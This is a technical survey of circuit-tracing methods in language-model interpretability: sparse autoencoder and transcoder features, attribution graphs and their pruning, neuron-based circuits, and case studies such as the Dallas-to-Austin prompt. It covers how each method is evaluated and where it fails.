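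Suppression is hard to draw partly because attribution graphs show only active features, and a fully suppressed feature is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names suppress a group of "can't answer" features, so a graph of a question about Michael Jordan would leave that group out. The researchers found these features by comparing such prompts with ones about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", where the features were active.

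Two suppressing steps in a row have a positive effect that neither arrow shows on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found an example when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. Features for an English opening quotation mark do little to promote "large" directly, but they suppress other features that would have suppressed it. The figure marks this indirect route with a dotted line, which a reader could mistake for a weak direct connection.

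### From one logit to a written answer

Direct attribution can rank an important part near the bottom, as it did with Frank's gate head. It also understates MLP 8 in the greater-than circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found a third example in the feature for adding 6 and 9, which also helps Claude 3.5 Haiku work out the year of a journal citation from its volume number. Suppressing the feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but it weakened later features enough to change the predicted year.

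Later attention heads can also amplify or cancel a contribution, and cancellation can give a part's direct score the opposite sign to its real effect. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* argues that a learned linear correction could in principle account for later attention, but not for later MLPs, because they are nonlinear. A head whose output points towards the answer only after an MLP has transformed it would not show up in the scores.

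A complete account of one logit covers only one token of an answer. A part may shift a logit without changing which token ranks highest. If it cuts the correct token's logit lead over its only rival from 6 to 4, the correct token still has a probability of about 98%. Raising one token's logit enough to change the answer doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. When Arad and colleagues amplified the "hair" feature too strongly, the model wrote "hair" over and over.

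Some features influence a whole line without promoting their word as the next token. When Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point in 25 poems, and the model ended the line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line that had ended in "peaceful night" became "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". The first token stayed the same, so a diagram of the logits at the start of that line might not have shown the change.

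## Sparse autoencoder features as nodes

The "primary" and "hair" features come from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a short list of features. Let $x$ be the activation vector at one place in the model, such as the output of one MLP layer at one token. An encoder turns it into feature activations $f$, and a decoder turns those into an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

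$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the direction that feature $i$ responds to, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, train both matrices by minimising

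$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second adds a penalty of $\lambda$ for each unit of activation, which keeps most features at zero on any one token. The dictionary usually has many more features than the vector has dimensions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses 32,768 features for each 512-dimensional activation vector in Pythia-70M, a small open-weight model.

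The penalty on feature activations also influences which features the dictionary contains. Suppose the model's activation at a double quotation mark inside a list is (2, 1). A double-quote feature with direction (1, 0) and a list feature with direction (0, 1) rebuild it exactly with activations of 2 and 1, for a penalty of $3\lambda$. A single feature for double quotes inside lists, with direction (0.89, 0.45), needs an activation of 2.24, for a penalty of only $2.24\lambda$. If the combination is common, training will favour the single feature, even if the model handles quotation marks and lists separately.

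### What a feature node adds

A feature node names a signal at one place in the network, such as "plural subject" in the output of the third MLP layer at the second token. It doesn't show how the model computed the signal, because the autoencoder receives only the resulting activation. Two models that reached the same vector by different calculations would get the same features. The node also doesn't show which later layers read the signal, since any of them could read it from the residual stream.

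Features work well as detection nodes because researchers can check their activations against any text. They also suit output mapping, since their decoder directions have a direct effect on each logit. They are less useful for routing, because attention scores depend on pairs of features.

Ge and colleagues give an example from GPT-2 small, in a text that contains "WebM" twice. At the second "Web", an induction head attends to the earlier "M" and copies it. The strongest contributions to the attention score come from a "Web" feature at the current token paired with a "preceded by Web" feature at the earlier "M". A diagram would need both nodes and a mark showing that they match. Another head in the same model attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues attribute this mainly to a bias term, so there is no query feature to draw.

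### Sparse feature circuits for subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues built circuits of features for a grammatical task. After "The athlete that the managers like", a model has to choose "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. They studied Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with autoencoders on the attention outputs, the MLP outputs and the residual stream. Each activation becomes

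$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\epsilon(x)$ is whatever the autoencoder fails to rebuild. This remainder becomes an error node. Keeping it means that the features and errors together still add up to the model's real activation.

To find the nodes that matter, Marks and colleagues compare pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let $m$ be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a node $a$ is the change in $m$ when activation patching gives the node its value from the second input:

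$$\text{IE} = m(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a \leftarrow a_{\text{patch}}) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

Measuring this exactly would take a separate run for every feature at every token. The researchers therefore estimate it from the slope of $m$:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{\text{clean}}} (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all the nodes at once. The estimate can be inaccurate when the effect levels off. Suppose a plural feature goes from 0 to 4, and $m$ rises by 0.5 per unit until the feature reaches 2, then stops rising. The true effect is 1, but the slope at the start gives an estimate of 2. Averaging the slope over points between the two values brings the estimate close to 1. Marks and colleagues use ten such points because the simple estimate was too low in the earliest layers.

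They average the estimates over many pairs, then keep the nodes whose effect exceeds one threshold and the edges whose effect exceeds another. They choose both thresholds, and lowering them gives a larger circuit.

The resulting diagrams show two pathways. In one, features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. The other starts the same way, but features that mark the boundaries of the relative clause help carry the subject's number to the end of the clause, where the model predicts the verb. Gemma-2-2B also has features that detect the number of the main noun in a phrase and stay active until the phrase ends.

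The figures group many nodes into a few labelled boxes, with rectangles for features and triangles for error nodes. Nobody can read an error node's meaning from its activations, so Marks and colleagues labelled the triangles by their positions or by the features grouped with them. If a triangle is in a box marked "noun number detection", that label is therefore a guess about what the error node does.

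### What happens without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing every node outside the circuit at its mean. They scored faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with every node fixed. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. When they used neurons as nodes instead, they needed about 1,500 in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance.

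These counts make the features look better than they should, because a neuron is a single number, whereas an error node in Pythia-70M is a vector of 512 numbers that may contain anything the autoencoder missed. The researchers therefore consider the comparison unfair and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited how well a circuit of any size could perform. Some of the information the model needs for agreement must therefore be in the unlabeled part of the activations, although some of the disruption may also come from small reconstruction errors that build up from layer to layer.

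The circuits in the published figures are much smaller than the circuits that perform well. Marks and colleagues set the threshold so that they could label every node by hand, which left 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21. This score covers only the later two thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to specific words and the test sentences use different words.

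A small feature circuit can also show a stronger preference than the full model. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, applied the method to sentences with a temporary ambiguity. If a comma follows "After the politician signed the bill", the politician signed the bill, while "was" makes the bill the subject of a new clause. The circuit for such sentences in Pythia-70M has 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its preference between the two continuations is about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. A circuit for a related type of sentence has 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. Hanna and Mueller take both scores as signs of missing features and estimate that a score near 1 would require many hundreds of features.

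### Task-detection and task-execution features

Given the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a language model can answer "slow" by inferring that the task is to produce opposites. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to such prompts and to Gemma-1 2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M. They gave each feature a separate node for each type of token, such as the arrows and the example outputs, and summed its effects over all tokens of that type.

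Two groups of features stood out. Task-execution features are active just before the model has to perform a task. In ordinary text, one such feature, for opposites, is active on the "and" in "hot and cold". Task-detection features are active where an example shows the task completed. The table gives the share of each group's total activation that falls on each of three types of token, averaged over tasks.

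| Token type | Task-detection features | Task-execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Example output ("cold") | 96.76% | 6.46% |
| Arrow | 0.0% | 89.80% |
| Example input ("hot") | 3.22% | 3.2% |

Adding a single task-execution feature to a prompt with no examples usually improved the model's predictions on one task or a few similar ones, such as translations. This is better evidence for the feature's label than its activations alone.

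To test whether detection drives execution, the researchers removed the detection features' directions and measured how much the execution features' activations fell. They fell substantially for most tasks, but the link was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning a present-tense verb into its "-ing" form. The researchers held attention patterns fixed, so the experiment shows that attention carries the detected task to the arrow but doesn't explain why the heads at the arrow attend to the examples.

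The circuits also cover only the last eight of the model's 18 layers (10 to 17, counting from zero), where 500 nodes reached a faithfulness of 0.6 on average. Kharlapenko and colleagues excluded the earlier layers because these mostly process individual tokens and because the estimates of indirect effects were less accurate there.

### Transcoders and edges through an MLP layer

The edges between features before and after an MLP layer are hard to interpret, even when the features themselves are well labeled. A signal between them passes through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the strength of the connection changes with the input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. Testing that prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate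 the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do.

Their solution is to replace the MLP layer with a transcoder, which has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder but a different target in its loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output and $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$. An active feature adds $z_i$ times its decoder direction to the residual stream. A feature in a later transcoder takes the dot product of the stream with its own encoder direction. The contribution of feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ at the same token is therefore

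$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{depends on the input}} \times \underbrace{\left(d_i \cdot e_j\right)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$ and $e_j$ is the encoder direction of feature $j$. If the Polish-surname feature has an activation of 3 and the fixed weight is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. An English-surname feature with a fixed weight of 0.4 contributes nothing on this prompt because it is inactive, but its weight suggests that it would contribute on others.

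A diagram based on transcoders can thus show what a connection did on one prompt and what it would do on others. The fixed weight doesn't guarantee the effect on other prompts, because some large weights are interference. The formula covers only connections within one token position. For connections through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues multiply by the head's attention weight, which they treat as given.

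The researchers tested how informative these connections are by working out what features in GPT-2 small respond to without reading any text that activates them. For one feature, the connections led back to semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. They guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in academic citations. The texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

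Dunefsky and colleagues also returned to the greater-than task, keeping only a few transcoder features or neurons of MLP 10 at a time. With fewer than 24, features performed better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature caused a sharp drop in performance, apparently because it raises all two-digit endings about equally. They ranked both features and neurons by how much their activations varied across prompts, which may not identify the neurons with the largest effects.

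Anthropic's attribution graphs use a related design, the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.

### The case for neurons

Neurons work better as nodes than earlier comparisons suggested, which weakens an argument that partly motivated the use of learned features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a circuit of about 100 MLP neurons is enough to control subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and that faithfulness is nearly perfect with about 200.

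Most of the improvement came from changing what counted as a neuron. An MLP layer computes its neurons' activations and then mixes them into an output vector. Earlier studies treated the coordinates of that vector as neurons, but each coordinate combines contributions from the whole layer. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

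Relevance patching (RelP), a better way of estimating effects, closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. It freezes the model's nonlinear steps at their values for a given input, then multiplies each part's activation by the resulting slope. RelP needs one backward pass, while the researchers' version of the averaging method needed ten.

Neurons have an advantage in a circuit diagram because they are part of the model, so they need no trained dictionary, reconstruction or error nodes. Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas example in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with large effects, selected 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top prediction as expected for five of the six.

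A short list of neurons does not guarantee a readable diagram. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges instead of nodes, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) report that the neurons also vary between examples of the same task, and they give preliminary evidence that features do not solve this problem.

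### Neurons inside the dictionary

Transcoders and neurons overlap a good deal. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 open-source transcoders for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both point in nearly the same direction as those of a single neuron. They treat a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate signals, as Neuronpedia does with its two labels.

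Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but in the second half of a model they often account for around half of all feature activations or more. They are much rarer in early layers. Neuron features also seem to contribute most of what makes a transcoder respond like the real MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by comparing how the outputs of the two respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the transcoders scored about 0.3. The neuron features alone scored about the same, and all the other features together scored only about 0.05.

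This result matters for the edge formula because a fixed weight between two transcoder features is a property of the transcoder. It describes the model only if the transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP layer does, and there is little evidence of this for features that don't correspond to neurons. But the test covers only small changes, so it could miss larger changes that the transcoder predicts well.

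### What learned features still offer

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found signals that transcoders separate but single neurons do not. They looked for neurons and transcoder features that respond to particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most activated the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. In another case, when Gemma 3 4B was given the Russian word for "red" to translate, three neurons in layer 22 were active, each of which also responds to unrelated things. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons isolated "red". The researchers are unsure how far these signals function as units in the model itself.

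Features are also easier to label over their full range of activations. A neuron is about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature at its strongest activations, but its weaker activations are more mixed.

Marks and colleagues showed that feature labels can be good enough to guide changes to a classifier. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. On balanced data, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit irrelevant to the profession, many because they concerned gender, and removed them. The match with gender fell to 54.0%, close to chance, and the match with profession rose to 88.5%. They abandoned the same experiment with neurons, again meaning coordinates of the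 model's activation vectors, because they could interpret almost none of them.

### How the dictionary changes the diagram

The nodes available for a feature diagram depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features from large autoencoders into smaller ones and found that some carried information the smaller ones lacked. A small dictionary can therefore leave a signal out of the diagram. Other features in the large autoencoders were combinations of features from smaller ones, like the feature for double quotes inside lists in the invented example. A larger dictionary might split one "double quote" node into several, and neither version would be the correct one. Leask and colleagues suggest choosing a size that suits the task.

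The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting values, as *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) documents. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same with transcoders. They trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their starting values on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and counted the features in one that had a close match in the other.

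| Features in the transcoder | Features with a match | Matched features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

A dictionary about 30 times larger had only slightly more than twice as many matched features. In the largest transcoder, matched features account for only 13.7% of all activations. Two researchers who trained such transcoders on the same model and text would therefore get mostly different nodes for the same prompt. The count excludes looser matches, so some of the unmatched features may still have similar counterparts.

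Many features that don't correspond to neurons hardly moved from their random starting directions during training. In another type of transcoder, which switches a feature off unless its activation exceeds a learned threshold, most of the features still in use did move. Shabalin and Piotrowski also started the encoder from the directions of real neurons. This raised the share of features whose encoders resembled a neuron's after training from 11% to 92%, and the transcoder reached the same loss in fewer steps.

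## Attribution graphs: reducing thousands of features to a readable figure

A short prompt can activate thousands of transcoder features with millions of edges between them, but the published figure may contain only half a dozen boxes. *Circuit Tracing* describes the steps that reduce the full graph to that figure. Every step discards information, and at most steps a person chooses what to discard. Anthropic's researchers applied this process to Claude 3.5 Haiku and to 18L, a small research model with 18 layers.

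### Training a stand-in for the MLP layers

Unlike an ordinary transcoder, a cross-layer transcoder imitates all the MLP layers together. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

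Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the attempted copy of the real MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}^\ell - y^\ell \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_\ell \sum_i \tanh\left(c\, \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^\ell \rVert\, a_i^\ell\right)$$

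The tanh levels off, so a feature that is already strongly active costs little more if it becomes stronger still.

Letting each feature write to many layers shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer gave a seven-step chain, all of "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide a real process. In the longer graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforced each other from layer to layer, and if the original model does this too, the shorter graph misrepresents it.

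The researchers choose the number of features and the strength of the penalty. They aimed for an average in the low hundreds of active features per token, because in early trials this seemed to give interpretable graphs, so the need for a readable figure influenced the dictionary before they chose a prompt. In the 30-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features are active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error is 21.7%. The 10-million-feature dictionary for 18L has an error of about 11.5%. The researchers estimate that training takes about 210 hours on an H100 chip for 2 million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, and over 3,800 hours for 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter one.

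### Forcing agreement on one prompt

When features from the largest 18L dictionary replaced the MLP layers, the resulting model's top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Still, a replacement model that predicts a different token half the time is a poor basis for explaining the original's predictions.

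For each prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. It reuses the attention patterns and normalisation denominators from the original model's run on that prompt. At every layer and token, it also adds the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's approximation. These differences become the error nodes, and adding them makes the local model's outputs match the original's exactly.

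The local model matches the original model because of how it is calculated, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. A dictionary that had learned nothing would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply everything. *Circuit Tracing* compares the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

### Computing the edges

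With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} (d_s^\ell)^\top J_\ell\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^\ell$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ adds up every route from the source's token and layer $\ell$ to the target's token and layer, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges entering a feature sum to its total input before the threshold.

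In an invented example, a "Texas" feature at the token "Dallas" has an activation of 4, and two attention heads carry its signal to a "say Austin" feature at the last token. One head has an attention weight of 0.5 and passes the signal on with a strength of 0.6, which gives 0.30. The other has an attention weight of 0.2 and a strength of −0.5, which gives −0.10. These add up to 0.20, and multiplying by the activation of 4 gives an edge of 0.8.

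The graph would show one positive edge, but not that two heads were involved or that one opposed the other. It also would not explain why either head attended to "Dallas". Query-key attributions, added in a July 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, are meant to explain this.

### Pruning

To decide what to keep, the pruning algorithm replaces every edge with its absolute value and divides it by the total entering the same target. If $N$ is the resulting matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

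$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the logit for "Austin" receives +6 from "say Austin", +1 directly from "Dallas" and −1 from an error node. Their shares are 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. Suppose also that "say Austin" receives +3 from "Texas" and +1 from "capital", and that "Texas" receives input only from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" through "Texas" is then 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, and its direct influence adds 0.125. The error node's influence is also 0.125, even though it lowers the logit, because the calculation ignores signs.

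By default, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The researchers set these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The table shows how the node threshold affects a graph for "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which 18L completes with "SG".

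| Threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that the graph accounts for, weighted by each node's influence. Pruned nodes count as errors.

### Grouping by hand and redrawing

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. To simplify them further, researchers label the features and group those with similar roles into supernodes, each drawn as a box. When 18L completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so the three features share a box.

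How the researchers group features depends on the claim a figure is meant to illustrate. Sometimes they group features that are active in similar contexts, and sometimes features with similar outputs or connections. They generally want the members of a group to promote one another and to push later nodes in the same direction. None of the automatic clustering methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

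A group's label may describe only a small part of what its features do. For example, in a graph for a prompt about the sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" group includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on mentions of him.

An edge between two boxes sums the contributions of the sending features and takes a weighted average over the receiving ones. The simplified figure also leaves out nodes that the researchers consider necessary but boring, such as features that mark an addition prompt as mathematical. The researchers deliberately don't measure how much of the model's answer the remaining boxes account for, so a completeness of 0.70 for a pruned graph doesn't apply to the simplified figure made from it.

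### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether it had identified the state as an intermediate step or had memorised a link between the two cities.

Four of the features in the "capital" supernode respond most strongly to the exact word. Others are more general. One is active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and another on phrases for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The "Texas" supernode includes a feature for Texas law and government, which hardly matters for this prompt but could matter for others.

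The "Dallas" group promotes "Texas", and "capital" promotes "say a capital". Both "Texas" and "say a capital" raise the logit of "Austin", partly through a "say Austin" group and partly through direct connections to the output. The graph also has direct positive connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" features, which bypass "Texas". The model therefore seems to combine two-step reasoning with a shortcut, as Lindsey and colleagues describe. They also found a late feature that is active when "Austin" is the likely next token and lowers the "Austin" logit. They suspect that it regulates the model's confidence.

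After fixing the labels and groups, the researchers tested the graph by setting each group's features to a negative multiple of their normal activations in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "Texas". One would expect these results if the state and the request for a capital travel by separate routes.

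Some of that agreement comes from the method. The researchers hold the MLP outputs at precomputed values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects within that range have to match the graph. Changes in later features and in the model's answer provide the real test of the graph's predictions, and Lindsey and colleagues rely most on the answer.

They therefore tried to make the model answer with a particular city. They replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and took the "California" features from the resulting graph. They then ran the original prompt with the "Texas" features inhibited and the "California" features activated, and the model answered "Sacramento". Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some required activating the new features more strongly.

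The swap is good evidence for the intermediate step because the new state determined the answer even though the "Dallas" features could still push towards "Austin" directly. The swap doesn't show how much each route contributed to the original answer, because the researchers chose the strength of the injection.

A graph may also not explain the exact answer that an intervention produces. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Inhibiting the features for a first number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, and inhibiting those for a number ending in 9 changed it to 91. Both results support separate routes for size and final digit, because only the final digit changed. They don't support the explanation that the other number's last digit replaces the inhibited one. That would account for the 8, since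 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second answer would then end in 2, from 6 + 6.

### Where the method fails

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight about a quarter of the time, based on their own judgement of what counts as satisfying.

Frozen attention can remove the step a reader wants explained. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, and it picked (B), 1945. The graph traces the answer to a feature active on tokens after "(B)", but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as correct. Investigating further, the researchers found three "correct answer" features that play a crucial part, but they could only guess at the rest of the mechanism.

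Error nodes can dominate a graph. In the graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the words that caused it. The prompt was unlike most of the transcoder's training text, which probably made the reconstruction worse. Safety researchers are often interested in unusual prompts like this one.

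Attribution graphs omit inactive features, such as the suppressed "can't answer" features in the Michael Jordan example. Finding the relevant ones means searching among tens of millions. Active features can also have awkward gaps, because a specific feature may cover some of the cases a general one would otherwise cover. For example, a feature for US cities may exclude New York and Los Angeles.

Combining graphs from many prompts is difficult too. For features $i$ and $j$ with a fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between them, *Circuit Tracing* proposes the adjusted weight

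$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where the averages run over ordinary text. If the two features are never active together, the adjusted weight is zero. This removes many meaningless connections, but it would also remove a connection through which one feature always silences another, and some tiny weights become large because their features are so often active together.

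The hardest problem is that the replacement may reach the same activations by different means. The researchers checked this in 18L. Over 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the mismatch grew considerably over later layers. A short path in an attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one, all else equal.

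### Goodfire looks for a known circuit

For most prompts, nobody knows the model's true mechanism well enough to check the graph against it. The interpretability company Goodfire chose the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, where a good deal was already known. The known circuit relies mainly on MLP layers, which should suit a cross-layer transcoder.

Goodfire trained one with 589,824 features on 100 million tokens of web text. On average, 79 features were active per token, and the replacement model had a token accuracy of 59%, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire then made an attribution graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". It took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten highest logits and examined a hand-picked selection of them across starting years from the whole century. It didn't group features into supernodes.

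The most influential features promote large numbers. One of them is active just before the later years in lists of dates, including a date in Roman numerals. It lowers endings up to about 12 and raises higher ones, whatever the starting year. This looks right for the 1711 prompt, but given 1790, the feature still raises 62. Another feature contributes only when the starting year ends in 06 to 14, raising endings from 10 to about 30 and lowering larger ones. Goodfire also found features for odd and even numbers, which it had not expected.

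These results are stronger evidence that the features are relevant than for the mechanism. The method found relevant features without being told where to look, but several of the main ones don't compare two numbers as the neurons in the earlier study did. Features with narrow ranges could still produce a moving cutoff together. A graph for 1711 alone can't show whether they do, because it leaves out features that are active only for other years. The earlier study selected its neurons using many prompts, so the two studies differ in how they chose parts as well as in the kind of part they chose.

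### Grouping features by rule

In August 2025, researchers from five organisations published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a review of the field, on Neuronpedia. Its authors include the lead researchers at Anthropic and several people who have tested or extended their method elsewhere, so the outside work is not entirely independent.

Outsiders can make attribution graphs with the *circuit-tracer* library and Neuronpedia, but reading them is still slow. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced person. The paper's method groups the features of a Gemma-2-2B graph by fixed rules. It takes 14 to 24 minutes per prompt on one modest graphics processor, including making the graph.

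A language model picks out the main concepts in the prompt and writes four or five similar prompts about them, called probes. The software then records where each feature is most active in each probe. One feature peaks on "is", "the" and "as" in the probes, always just before "capital", so the software's rules name it "Say (capital)". From the Dallas prompt alone, where it peaks on "is", it could be mistaken for a detector of that word.

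Each feature receives one of four roles: a detector for one word, a detector for a family of related words, a feature spread across a phrase, or a "say X" feature. Features with the same role and name form a supernode. The word detectors correspond roughly to detection, and the "say X" features to output mapping. No role corresponds to signal routing, as expected in graphs that hold attention fixed.

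Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by trying to change one answer into another, such as Indianapolis into Saint Paul. They suppressed the groups for the first state and amplified those for the second, letting attention change in response. As a control, they did the same with random features from the same layers. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model produced the first part of the new answer.

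| Task | Pairs | Grouped features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of the book with a character | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of the painter of a work | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The rates for grouped features are generous because the researchers tried up to seven combinations of groups for each pair and, if the default strength failed, searched for one that worked. They also made several attempts with random features and searched over strengths, so this can't account for most of the gap. But it does mean that someone couldn't tell from a label alone which groups to change, or by how much. For state capitals, changing the city, state and capital groups together was the best choice for only 15% of pairs.

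In three of the four tasks, random features suppressed the original answer more than the labelled ones did. Stopping the model from saying "Austin" is therefore weak evidence that a group of features deserves its label, at least in this model, whereas getting it to say "Sacramento" is much stronger evidence.

For the Dallas prompt, a person had already published a grouping on Neuronpedia, which allows a direct comparison. In the table, "replacement" is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that flows through the grouped features.

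| Grouping | Features used | Supernodes | Completeness | Replacement | Successful swaps to Austin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a person | 21 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 38 of 49 |
| By rule | 458 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 40 of 49 |

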